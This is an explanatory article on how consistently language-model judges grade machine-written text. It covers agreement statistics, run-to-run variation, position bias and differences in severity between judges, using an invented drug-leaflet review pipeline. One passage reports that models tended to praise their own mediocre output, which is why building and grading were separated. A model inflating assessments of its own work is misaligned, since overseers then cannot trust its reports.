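# Repeated independent reviews and graded verdicts for machine-generated text: how reliable they are

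## How generated text is reviewed and what reliability means

Language models now write summaries, product descriptions, replies to customers and patient information in bulk. Few organisations have enough staff to read all of this text before it goes out, so many have another language model read each draft and return a grade. Researchers call this practice LLM-as-a-judge (LLM stands for large language model). It has become the dominant way to evaluate language models, according to *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026). An *LLM judge* is a language model prompted to review text and return a grade or verdict.

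Such a grade measures the text, and measurement theory distinguishes its reliability from its validity. *Reliability* means that the same text gets the same grade when it is graded again. *Validity* means that the grade tracks what it should, here the quality of the text. This sense of reliability is narrower than the everyday one, in which a reliable judge is one whose grades people can trust. Schroeder and Wood-Doughty (2024) point out in *Can You Trust LLM Judgments?* that a model can be consistently wrong and still count as reliable.

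### The review pipeline

Most review pipelines follow the same steps:

1. A *generator*, the model or stage that writes or revises the text, produces a draft.
2. One or more *reviewers* read the draft. A reviewer can be a person or a model. Each returns a list of faults, a *verdict*, or both. The verdict is the reviewer's final output: a number, a letter grade, or a decision such as pass, revise or fail.
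3. The pipeline compares the verdicts with a *pass mark*, the grade or vote count at which a text moves to the next stage.
4. A text that reaches the pass mark goes out. A text that falls short either returns to the generator along with its list of faults, or the organisation drops it.

One cycle of review and, where needed, revision is a *review round*. A text may go through several.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a pipeline like this for software in *Harness design for long-running application development* (2026). One model builds part of an application. A separate evaluator model then clicks through the running program as a user would and grades it on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score falls below the threshold for its criterion, the work goes back with detailed feedback. Anthropic separated building from grading because its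 models tended to praise their own output, even when a human could see it was mediocre.

Some pipelines separate the roles further and open a new session for every reading. In a *fresh review*, the reviewer sees neither the production history nor any earlier review. Researchers who employ people to label texts have long followed a similar rule. In *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff requires coders, the people who assign the labels, to work from the same written instructions and not to discuss the task with each other. Coders who settle their doubts by discussion will agree more often, but their agreement no longer indicates whether other people could reproduce the labels from the instructions alone.

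An imaginary drug company needs leaflets for 1,000 medicines. A language model writes them all from one template, with slots for the medicine's use, dose, warnings and side effects. An LLM judge reads each leaflet in a new session and returns a grade from A to D with a list of faults. Leaflets graded A or B pass, those graded C go back for revision, and the company discards those graded D. Using a single template saves a great deal of work, but a fault in the template would appear in all 1,000 leaflets.

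### Forms of verdict

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three common formats for judging text. In pointwise scoring, the judge reads one text and gives it an absolute score. The company's A to D grades are an example. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads two texts and picks the better one or declares a tie. This would help the company choose between two drafts of the same leaflet, but the better draft may still be unfit to print. In reference-guided scoring, the judge also receives a reference answer, such as the approved dosing information for the medicine. This format suits factual material on which the judge's own knowledge may be poor.

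Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* lists human experts and code as graders alongside language models. A short script could check that every leaflet contains a heading for side effects. It would give the same answer every time, but it would also reject a good leaflet that words the heading differently. When several graders review one piece of work, the pipeline can require all of them to pass it or combine their results into a weighted total that must reach a threshold. For a task to be clear enough to grade, Anthropic says, two experts in the field should reach the same pass or fail verdict when working separately.

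### Four questions about a verdict

Suppose the judge gives the ibuprofen leaflet a B. Somebody deciding whether to rely on that B could ask four different things:

- Would the same judge give the leaflet a B again? This is *self-agreement*, and it is open to measurement by simply running the judge twice.
- Would a different judge also give it a B? This is *between-judge agreement*.
- Is B the right grade?
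- When judges get a grade wrong, do they get it wrong on the same leaflets? A mistake that several judges make on the same text is a *shared error*.

Krippendorff makes the same distinctions among the first three, which he calls stability, replicability and accuracy. He treats agreement between independent coders as stronger evidence than one coder's consistency, and a match with a trusted standard as stronger than either. Trusted standards are scarce, however. The company would not need a judge if it already had the correct grade for every leaflet. Researchers therefore usually measure agreement and hope that it gives some indication of accuracy.

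Repeated measurements can agree and still be wrong. Suppose a bathroom scale always reads two kilos heavy. A person who weighs 70 kilos steps on it five times and reads 72 each time. She then borrows a neighbour's scale, which has the same fault because it came off the same production line, and reads 72 five more times. All ten readings agree, but they are all two kilos too high. Ten more would not help, because averaging removes only random variation and these readings have none. To find the fault, she needs to weigh an object whose weight she already knows.

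Consistent measurements can still be wrong. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, illustrates this with a thermometer that reads two degrees high. The chapter adds that two LLM judges can share a bias, in which case their agreement does not protect against it. Norman and colleagues give the extreme example of a judge that always prefers whichever of two texts comes first, which would repeat its verdicts perfectly regardless of the texts' quality.

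Consistency is still necessary. If a judge gives a leaflet a B on Monday and a D on Tuesday, and nobody has changed the leaflet, at least one of the grades is wrong. But Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* that high agreement among judges is not evidence of valid evaluation. That is the safe position when nothing is known about the judges' faults, but an example from Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, suggests that it is too strict when more is known. Agreement is stronger evidence when the judges tend to err in different directions. In the example, an investor consults an optimistic analyst, who tends to recommend buying, and a pessimistic one, who tends to recommend selling. They seldom agree, but when both recommend buying, the investor has better grounds for confidence than if two optimists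 had recommended it.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) treats the accuracy of each judge and the correlation between judges' errors as separate components of reliability.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest statistic is *exact agreement*, the share of texts on which two verdicts match. The verdicts can come from two reviewers or from one reviewer on two occasions. Some verdicts match by chance, and how many do depends on the number of grades and how often each is given. Two reviewers who toss coins to choose between pass and fail will match half the time. With three equally likely grades, they would match a third of the time. If both reviewers give the same grade to most texts, chance matches are much more common.

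Suppose two reviewers each pass 95% of the 1,000 leaflets. If they did this at random, without reading them, they would both pass 0.95² = 90.25% of the leaflets and both fail 0.05² = 0.25%, so they would agree on 90.5%. Two reviewers with 90% raw agreement at that pass rate have therefore done slightly worse than chance. Each fails 50 leaflets and they disagree on 100, which is possible only if they never fail the same leaflet.

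*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. It takes the agreement that two raters achieved beyond chance and divides it by the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement equal to chance, and negative for agreement below chance. For the two judges above, it is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05. If they agreed on 95% of the leaflets, both would reject the same 25, each would reject another 25 that the other accepted, and kappa would be 0.47.

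Reviewers can agree 95% of the time and still have a coefficient this low, which some researchers have found paradoxical. Artstein and Poesio defend the result on the grounds that when nearly everything falls into one category, a reviewer can score high agreement, and even high accuracy, by choosing that category indiscriminately. The test is therefore whether reviewers agree on the rare category. For the drug company, that category is the bad leaflets, which the review is meant to find.

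Kappa in its basic form handles two raters and counts every mismatch alike. *Krippendorff's alpha* is more flexible. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, presents it as a general measure of how far observers, judges or instruments agree when they describe the same objects. It starts from disagreement:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

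Alpha can be calculated for any number of judges, even when some verdicts are missing. It estimates chance agreement from all the judges' pooled verdicts, whereas kappa uses each judge's own pass rate. A steady difference in *severity*, where one judge grades harder than another, therefore counts fully as disagreement in alpha but only partly in kappa.

Alpha's most useful feature for letter grades is that it can weight a mismatch by its size. For example, two judges might each grade the same 1,000 leaflets, give 500 As, 450 Bs, 30 Cs and 20 Ds, and match on 960 of them. The other 40 could be borderline cases between A and B, or leaflets that got an A from one judge and a D from the other. One common weighting squares the distance between grades, so A against B counts as 1 and A against D counts as 9.

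| The 40 mismatches | Exact agreement | Alpha, all mismatches equal | Alpha, squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 96% | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| A against D | 96% | 0.93 | 0.58 |

When the mismatches are A against D, no leaflet gets a D from both judges, so the judges don't agree on which leaflets are worst. Neither exact agreement nor unweighted alpha shows this.

The customary threshold for sufficient agreement is 0.8. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) apply it to an LLM judge's agreement with itself and with others. The threshold is a convention that Artstein and Poesio trace to a 1980 textbook by Krippendorff, which also allowed tentative conclusions from 0.67 upwards. Krippendorff later called 0.8 "a pretty low standard", while a scale popular in medicine describes values between 0.6 and 0.8 as substantial. Artstein and Poesio found in their own work that only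 values above 0.8 gave labels of reasonable quality, but they doubt that one cutoff suits every purpose.

There are good reasons for the doubt. The raw agreement needed to reach 0.8 depends on the pass rate. At a 95% pass rate it is about 98%, so two judges can disagree on only 19 of the 1,000 leaflets. The choice of distance measure can change the result even more. In one of their own labelling experiments, Artstein and Poesio obtained values of alpha from 0.12 to nearly 1 depending on how they measured the distance between two answers, so an alpha is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

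### False passes and false fails

Agreement statistics compare verdicts with other verdicts. Finding out whether the verdicts are right requires comparing them with the truth, or with the best available substitute. Researchers call these trusted answers *gold labels*. For the leaflets, gold labels might come from pharmacists who check each leaflet against the approved information for the medicine.

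A judge at a pass mark can go wrong in two ways. A *false pass* is a bad text that the pipeline accepts. A *false fail* is a good text that it rejects. Suppose the pharmacists find 40 bad leaflets among the 1,000, and the judge's verdicts turn out as follows, with C and D both counting as a fail:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good leaflets | 940 | 20 (false fails) | 960 |
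| Bad leaflets | 10 (false passes) | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |

The judge is right on 970 of the 1,000 leaflets, or 97%, but a judge that passed every leaflet would be right on 96%. The separate error rates are much more informative. This judge passes 10 of the 40 bad leaflets, a false pass rate of 25%, and fails 20 of the 960 good ones, a false fail rate of about 2%. A false pass is also more serious, because a patient may then read a wrong dose, while a false fail only wastes a revision.

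In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) calls the two errors false accepts and false rejects, and stresses that measuring either rate requires gold labels. Reliability coefficients from a single judge's verdicts are much easier to obtain, but they depend on both the judge and how widely the texts differ in quality, and they cannot separate the two effects. If the judge in the leaflet example returned the same 1,000 verdicts on a second run, its self-agreement would be perfect, but the same ten bad leaflets would go out.

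Suppose the company adds a second judge, which also passes 10 of the 40 bad leaflets, and sends out only the leaflets that both judges pass. If the two judges' misses are unrelated, the second judge will miss about a quarter of the ten bad leaflets that the first missed, so two or three will reach patients. If both judges miss the same ten, the second review catches none of them and all ten reach patients. Yet in that case the judges agree on all 40 bad leaflets, whereas they would agree on only about 25 if their misses were unrelated.

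## How often one judge repeats its own verdict

Self-agreement is the easiest property of a judge to measure, because it needs neither correct answers nor a second judge. Reported results vary widely, from judges that repeat 97% or more of their verdicts to judges that give mixed verdicts on more than a third of the texts within three runs.

### Why identical requests give different verdicts

A language model writes its review one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step the model computes a score for every possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities. *Temperature* is the setting that controls how random the draw is. If token i has score zᵢ and the temperature is T, its probability is

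pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Suppose the judge has written "The dosage section is" and only two words could plausibly follow, "clear" and "incomplete", with "clear" scoring one point higher. The judge writes "clear" 73% of the time at temperature 1, 88% at 0.5, and more than 99% at 0.2. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software takes the highest-scoring token every time instead.

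One different word can change the grade, because the model builds each new token on the text it has already written. Once it has written "incomplete", it has to go on to describe something missing, which tends to lead to a lower grade. Two runs on the same leaflet can therefore reach a B and a C by different lines of reasoning.

Temperature 0 removes the random draw but not all of the variation. A hosted model's server processes requests from many customers together in batches, and a customer cannot see or control how busy the server is. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition slightly affects the total, and that order can depend on the size of the batch. The differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens with almost equal scores, after which two runs of the same review diverge. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*,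 treat this mechanism as settled engineering knowledge.

Hosted models also change over time. Some model names are aliases, which the provider can point at a newer version or retire. A dated name usually fixes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, but the provider can still change the software that runs them. Some providers return a "fingerprint" meant to identify the current setup. Zhu and Zhang tested four providers and found fingerprints of little use. Two providers returned none. OpenAI's took 19 values in one day, and runs that shared a value agreed no more often than runs that did not. DeepSeek's stayed the same even though the model's answers changed.

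### Repeated runs with random sampling

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three judges three times each on the same texts, with the same prompt and a temperature of 0.6. The judges were Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters), a Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, and Qwen 3 (32 billion parameters). All three are open models from 2024 and early 2025, and much stronger judges are now available.

The tests included SummaC, in which the judge decides whether a summary is factually consistent with its source article, and MT-Bench, in which it reads two chatbot conversations and picks the better one or declares a tie. The table gives each judge's agreement with itself as Krippendorff's alpha. It also compares the judges' SummaC labels with human labels using *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones. A judge that always gave the same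 label would score 50%.

| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy, average single run | Accuracy, majority of three runs | Accuracy, sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

No judge reached the customary threshold of 0.8 on either benchmark. Qwen 3, the steadiest, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons. When the judges scored summaries from 1 to 5 on separate qualities, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were fairly steady on coherence and factual consistency, but all three judges were unsteady on fluency. Adding runs, up to ten, left the self-agreement figures about the same. This is expected, because more runs give a more precise measure of a judge's instability but don't make any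 single run more stable.

A majority vote over three runs was more accurate than the average single run for every judge, by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. For DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, it also beat the best single run. Voting makes the judge's usual verdict more likely, so it improves accuracy only where that verdict is right. If a judge labels a summary correctly in 80% of its runs, the majority of three independent runs will be right with probability 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2, or about 90%. But if the judge labels a summary correctly in only 20% of its runs, voting lowers the chance of a correct label to about 10%.

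With sampling turned off, the judges repeated their verdicts exactly but seemed slightly less accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier see this as a trade-off, but their evidence is weak because accuracy fell by only 0.2 to 0.7 points, no more than one standard deviation of the single-run scores. The gain from voting is better supported.

A run without sampling (temperature 0) can still differ from the majority of sampled runs, because it picks the most likely next word each time, and that may not lead to the most likely verdict. Suppose a judge could open its review of a leaflet in four ways. One opening has a 40% probability and leads to a fail. The other three have a 20% probability each and lead to a pass. With sampling on, the judge passes the leaflet in 60% of runs, so a majority vote will usually pass it. With sampling off, the judge always takes the 40% opening and fails it.

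Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, used fewer texts and far more repetitions. Two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1. Yagubyan defines a pair's *flip rate* as the share of runs that differ from the most common verdict. The flip rate averaged 13.6% but varied widely between pairs. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, and each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on at least eight pairs. Each also had eight pairs with flip rates above 20%. The highest flip rate was 56%, which could exceed 50% because the judges could also declare a tie.

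Both answers in these pairs were good by design, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10, so the judges often had little reason to prefer one. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers from run to run, so some of the flips may come from a preference for the first or second position.

On average, a single run matched the majority verdict of all 50 runs 86.6% of the time. The majority of three runs was enough to reach 90%, and 11 runs were enough to reach 95%. More runs helped least for the 15 least stable pairs, which needed 15 runs to reach 90% and did not reach 95% even with 50. When a judge splits almost evenly between two answers, the majority is so slim that repeated runs may not identify it reliably.

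### What temperature 0 achieves

Yagubyan repeated the comparisons at temperature 0, ten times per pair. The average flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, whose verdicts on one pair still split evenly. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the hosting service, though the shuffled order may again have contributed. In safety evaluations, a grader's pass or fail can decide whether a model is deployed. *Necessary but Not Sufficient* (Tamba, 2026) similarly concludes that controlling the temperature in these evaluations is necessary for reproducible grading but does not guarantee it.

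The broadest evidence at temperature 0 comes from Norman and colleagues, who collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges in March and April 2026. They tested 16 of the judges for repeatability by running each item three to five times, with caching disabled so that the software could not return a stored answer. Retest reliability, their measure of a judge's agreement with itself, averaged 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on JudgeBench, a harder benchmark in which one answer is objectively better. The drop varied by judge, with Gemini 2.5 Flash falling from 0.988 to 0.915 and Gemini 3.1 Pro staying at about 0.98.

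These judges included some of the strongest models of spring 2026, but Norman and colleagues suppressed the built-in reasoning of the models that have it. Their figures may not apply to a judge that reasons at length before grading.

Zhu and Zhang found much less stability in a preregistered audit, for which they fixed their tests and thresholds in advance. They wanted to study whether a model could assess a solution from its partial working, but they first required the judge to pass a stability check, and it never did. In one check, each of 100 requests asked the judge to rank ten solutions to an arithmetic problem. When Zhu and Zhang sent the same requests, byte for byte, a day later, only 78 returned the same ranking, short of the 99 they had required. Nothing in the recorded metadata had changed.

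They first suspected that the hosted model had changed overnight, so they sent the 100 requests five times a day on two days. The median agreement was 80.5% between runs on the same day and 80.0% between runs on different days. A second round, on five further days, gave 81.5% and 81.0%. Verdicts therefore varied almost as much within a day as between days. The variation was not limited to one company, since the median same-day agreement at four providers ranged from 74% to 88%.

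Zhu and Zhang tested an open model on a private server, using software designed to give the same result whatever the batch size. When the server was quiet, 98.7% of rankings in well-formed replies matched from run to run. With eight other streams of requests running at the same time, the figure fell to 89%. Heavy traffic can therefore cause about as much variation as they saw in the hosted services, although this does not prove that traffic was the cause there.

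### Exact repetition and near repetition

The 78% figure uses a strict definition of agreement, under which two rankings of ten solutions match only if all 45 pairs are in the same order. On the same 100 requests, the judge chose the same top solution 95 times and kept 98.6% of all pairs in the same order. Half of the 22 changed rankings differed only in the order of two neighbouring solutions. For a pipeline that uses only the best of ten drafts, the relevant figure is 95%.

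In an earlier part of the audit, a model estimated the probability that each of four solutions was correct. Repeated estimates typically differed by less than 0.01, yet the typical correlation between the original ranking and the repeat was only 0.40. In about 84% of the tasks, all four solutions were right or all four were wrong, so there was no difference in correctness to rank. The estimates for the closest two solutions were usually almost identical, and even very small variations could reorder them. Zhu and Zhang simulated averaging up to 500 readings of every solution, and none of the simulated rankings met their stability requirement. These results show that rankings of near-ties can be unstable, but they are weaker evidence about how often a judge would repeat a grade on a leaflet.

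Numerical grades behave similarly. Yagubyan's judges also scored each answer separately, 50 times, on a scale from 1 to 10. Scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6. Suppose a judge gives a leaflet a 9 in 60% of runs, an 8 in 20% and a 10 in 20%, which gives a standard deviation close to this. Two runs will give the same score 44% of the time and will be within one point of each other 92% of the time.

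Staying within one point is enough for many purposes, such as sorting good leaflets from terrible ones, but not for judging a leaflet close to the pass mark. If the company passes leaflets that score 9 or more, this leaflet passes in 80% of runs, so two runs will reach opposite decisions 32% of the time. With a pass mark of 7, the same variation would never change the decision.

Averages over many texts are far steadier than individual scores because random differences largely cancel out. *ReFigBench* (2026) used a fixed version of GPT-5.4 to score 10,000 computer-made reconstructions of scientific figures three times. One system's average score was 69.4, 69.5 and 69.3 in the three runs, even though scores for the same figure typically had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. A company can therefore use a judge to test whether a new template improves its leaflets overall, even if that judge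 is too inconsistent to approve or reject individual leaflets.

### Steady items and unsteady grades

Many pipelines break a review into a checklist and pass a text only if it passes every item. This can make the overall verdict much less stable than the individual answers. If a judge passes each of 20 items in 99% of runs, and the items vary independently, it will pass the whole text in only about 82% of runs (0.99²⁰).

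Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) found an example of this with two recent models in *Into the Unknown*. In their benchmark, AI agents carry out research projects proposed by scientists and write them up as papers. A judge then checks each submission for integrity, completeness and scientific success. Under strict grading, a submission passes a category only if it passes every item in it. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each judged the same 52 submissions four times. The table shows how often each model's four runs all agreed.

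| Verdict | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Single items on the research itself | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Single items on integrity | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Pass or fail on integrity | 86.5% | 69.2% |
| Pass or fail on integrity and completeness together | 100% | 78.8% |
| Pass or fail on all three categories together | 100% | 98.1% |
| Overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent in its verdicts on single items, but GPT-6 Astra was much more consistent in its overall grade. This can happen because a changed verdict on one item changes the overall grade only when the other items don't already determine it.

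For example, two judges might each check a leaflet against 20 items, all of which it must pass. Judge A fails three items in every run, changes its answer on two others, and passes the remaining 15, so the leaflet fails every time. Judge B passes 19 items in every run and is evenly split on the last one. It repeats more of its item ratings than judge A, but its overall verdict is equally likely to be a pass or a fail, and four runs will all agree only one time in eight.

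Lee and colleagues suggest that something similar happened with their judges. Claude Opus 5.5's changes seem to have been more often on items that decided the result, and GPT-6 Astra's on submissions that were failing anyway. Failing submissions also explain GPT-6 Astra's two perfect scores, because it never passed a submission on integrity and completeness together, so its verdict was always the same. The integrity verdict and the overall grade are better for comparing the judges, because GPT-6 Astra's verdicts on those varied between submissions.

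The benchmark's designers chose GPT-6 Astra as their standard judge, although the other judge repeated its own verdicts on single items more consistently. They combined GPT-6 Astra's four runs by majority vote.

### Why the reported figures differ

Temperature probably explains much of the gap between the older and newer studies. Haldar and Hockenmaier's version of Qwen 3 had an alpha of 0.56 on MT-Bench at temperature 0.6. Norman and colleagues tested a smaller Qwen 3, with 8 billion parameters, on the same benchmark at temperature 0 and found a retest reliability of 0.992. Greater ability is unlikely to explain why the smaller model was so much more consistent. The two studies also used different prompts and selections of conversations, which may account for part of the difference.

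Judges give steadier verdicts on clear questions. In *Beyond the Document* (2026), a Claude judge regraded 60 answers from each test package without seeing its earlier grades, and gave the same pass or fail verdict on 97% to 100% of them. Yagubyan's judges had flip rates below 5% on knowledge questions, which are more likely to have one plainly right answer. On coding questions, the rates were 39% for GPT-4o-mini and 22% for GPT-4.1-mini. But there were only three coding questions, and the differences between question types were not statistically significant for either judge.

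How often a judge repeats its verdict also depends on the model. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), several OpenAI models tried to identify the step at which an AI agent had gone wrong, and each examined 20 records three times. The GPT-6 models gave the same answer all three times on most of the records, while the older GPT-5.5 and o3 did so on only a minority. The difference cannot come from the choice of texts, because all the models had the same task. But newer models are not always consistent, as Claude Opus 5.5's 57.7% shows.

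Some of the disagreement between studies comes from the choice of statistic. Suppose a judge can only pass or fail a text, and on every text it gives its usual verdict in 90% of runs. The same judge then produces all of these figures:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Flip rate | 10% |
| Two runs agree | 82% |
| Three runs all agree | 73% |
| Four runs all agree | 66% |

A 66% agreement rate over four runs and an 82% rate over two can describe equally consistent judges. Alpha would give another figure. Agreement also depends on the number of possible answers, because a judge can change a ranking of ten solutions in many more ways than a pass or fail verdict.

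The time between runs has had little measurable effect so far, but the tests cover short periods. Zhu and Zhang compared runs hours or days apart. Waiting overnight made almost no difference, but some days were less stable than others, and nothing they recorded predicted which. Norman and colleagues did all their testing within five weeks and did not check later whether the judges had changed. Neither study shows how well a judge would repeat its verdicts after six months, when the provider may have replaced the model.

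### Rewording the instructions

Repeating the same prompt cannot show how much a judge's verdict depends on the wording of its instructions. Yagubyan tested this with two prompts that asked for the same thing in different words. One told the model that it was an impartial judge, and the other asked it to act as a fair and unbiased evaluator and gave step-by-step instructions. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini each compared ten pairs of answers, 20 times with each prompt. The majority verdict differed between the prompts on two of the ten pairs for GPT-4o-mini and three for GPT-4.1-mini.

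Some of those changes may be chance, because the majority of 20 runs on a nearly tied pair can change even when the prompt stays the same. The test is also small. But extra runs will not remove any changes caused by the wording. If a judge prefers answer A in 70% of runs with one prompt and answer B in 70% of runs with another, more runs will make each result look more certain, but the two results will still conflict. To discover this, the company would need to run its judge with several versions of the instructions.

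### Steady judges that are wrong

Norman and colleagues measured whether their judges favoured an answer because of its position. They showed each pair in both orders, so a judge without this bias would choose the first position half the time. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 had a retest reliability of 0.992 but chose one position about 69% of the time, 19 percentage points above an even split. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a retest reliability of 0.988 and differed from an even split by 12.5 points. Of the 16 judges tested for both reliability and position bias, only these two had such high reliability and such a large bias.

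*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) compared model judges with people. GPT-2, a small and very old language model, wrote 300 answers to questions on facts, mathematics, reasoning, writing and following instructions. Nine people scored every answer from 0 to 100. Their scores agreed closely (the average correlation between two people was 0.967), so their average score is a reasonable standard. Two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, then scored each answer three times.

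| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Correlation with average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average difference from human score, in either direction | 27.7 points | 18.6 points |
| Average score above or below human score | 23.0 above | 9.5 above |

Both judges repeated their own scores almost perfectly on a scale with 101 possible scores, but neither agreed well with the human raters. Llama 3 was more consistent than the other judge but less accurate. On mathematics, its scores barely correlated with the human scores (0.026).

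These are weak judges by current standards, and Tiwari does not report the temperature, which may have been low enough to make matching scores likely. Stronger models would probably track the human scores better. But the average of Llama 3's three scores would still be about 23 points too high.

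## Whether different judges converge on the same grade

Averaging many runs of one judge removes its run-to-run variation but not its biases, such as grading too generously. Another judge may have different biases. How closely the two agree depends on how large the differences in bias are compared with the real differences between texts.

### The parts of a grade

Suppose the drug company turns its letter grades into numbers, from 4 for an A to 1 for a D, and the average leaflet scores 2.8. One judge gives the ibuprofen leaflet a 3. That grade could break down like this:

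| Part | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Average leaflet | 2.8 | The starting point |
| Text quality | +0.6 | Judges in general grade this leaflet above average |
| Severity | −0.5 | This judge grades all leaflets lower than other judges do |
| Particular reaction | −0.2 | This judge marks this leaflet down further, perhaps for a long table |
| Run noise | +0.3 | This part would differ on another run |
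| Grade | 3.0 | |

The same four parts explain why grades vary across many leaflets and judges. *Variance* measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average. If the parts are unrelated, their variances add up to the variance of the grades, and the reliability coefficient is the share that comes from the texts:

reliability = text variance / (text + severity + particular reaction + run noise)

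Suppose the variances are 1.0 for text quality, 0.5 for severity, 0.3 for particular reactions and 0.2 for run noise. The company can then compare three ways of reviewing a leaflet:

| Reviews | Calculation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| One run of one judge | 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) | 0.50 |
| Endless runs of one judge | 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.5 + 0.3) | 0.56 |
| One run from each of five judges | 1.0 / (1.0 + (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) / 5) | 0.83 |

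Running one judge endlessly removes only the run noise, while averaging five judges cuts all three unwanted parts of the variance to a fifth. This assumes that the judges' departures from the average are unrelated; if their mistakes are correlated, the gain is smaller. To estimate the variances, the company needs several judges to grade the same leaflets more than once. With only one run per judge, a judge's reaction to a particular leaflet can't be distinguished from run noise, as Stanford AIMS Lab explains for a similar design.

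The coefficient is seriously flawed because it counts whatever the judges' grades have in common as text quality, including shared errors. Suppose every judge overrates long leaflets, length has nothing to do with quality, and this error adds 0.5 to the variance. The coefficient rises from 0.50 to 0.60 (1.5 / 2.5) for one review and from 0.83 to 0.88 (1.5 / 1.7) for five judges, even though the grades are now worse. Real quality accounts for only 40% of the variance in single grades and 59% in the five-judge averages. If the judges instead overrate every leaflet by the same amount, the error adds no variance and the coefficient does not change.

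### Differences in severity

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured these parts in a preregistered audit of essay grading. Twelve judges from four providers graded 977 practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam, the ENEM, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Each judge graded every essay three times. The essays already had human scores from online correction services.

| Source of variance | Share of total |
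|---|---|
| The essay and its topic | 60.1% |
| Severity | 16.7% |
| Particular reactions to an essay or topic | 15.4% |
| Run noise | 7.8% |

These shares give a reliability of 0.60 for a single review, 0.65 for unlimited runs of one judge, and 0.88 for one run from each of five judges. As in the invented example, adding judges improves reliability far more than adding runs.

The judges differed greatly in severity when scoring the same essays. On average, the most lenient, Llama 3.3, scored them 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored them 189 points below, a gap of 219 points. Yet every judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation does not measure severity, because subtracting 200 points from every essay's score would leave it unchanged. Choosing a judge by its correlation with human scores therefore would not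 reveal that it might grade 200 points lower than another.

The correlations are low partly because human scores are unreliable. Sunkavalli also used ASAP, a collection of English school essays that two trained people had each scored. On its four essay sets, the best judge's correlation with one human rater ranged from 0.51 to 0.69, while the two humans' scores correlated with each other at 0.62 to 0.77.

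On ASAP, the harshest and most lenient of the eleven judges still available differed in severity by 15% to 33% of the scale, depending on the essay set. The two trained raters differed by 0.7% to 1.0%. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since the extremes of eleven judges will usually be further apart than two people. Sunkavalli therefore also compared standard deviations, which depend much less on the number of raters. The judges' severity still varied about 8 to 15 times as much as the trained raters'.

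Adding more judges would not necessarily bring a panel's grades closer to human scores, because the judges mostly erred in the same direction. Eleven of the twelve judges graded the Brazilian essays more harshly than humans did, and the average of all twelve was about 88 points below the human scores. On the English essays, all eleven judges were harsher than the human raters on every set.

The company could correct a judge's severity by comparing its grades with human grades on a sample of leaflets. Sunkavalli tested this with 100 human-scored essays, subtracting each judge's average error from its scores on other essays. The typical error fell from 191 to 160 points. Most of the error remained because a single adjustment cannot correct judging errors that vary from essay to essay, or any errors in the human scores.

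Such a correction may not carry over to other kinds of text. Llama 3.3 was the only lenient judge on the Brazilian essays, but it scored the English ones lower than the human raters did, by an average of 19% of the scale. Rewording the instructions barely changed the judges' ranking by severity in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English.

### Rankings and absolute grades

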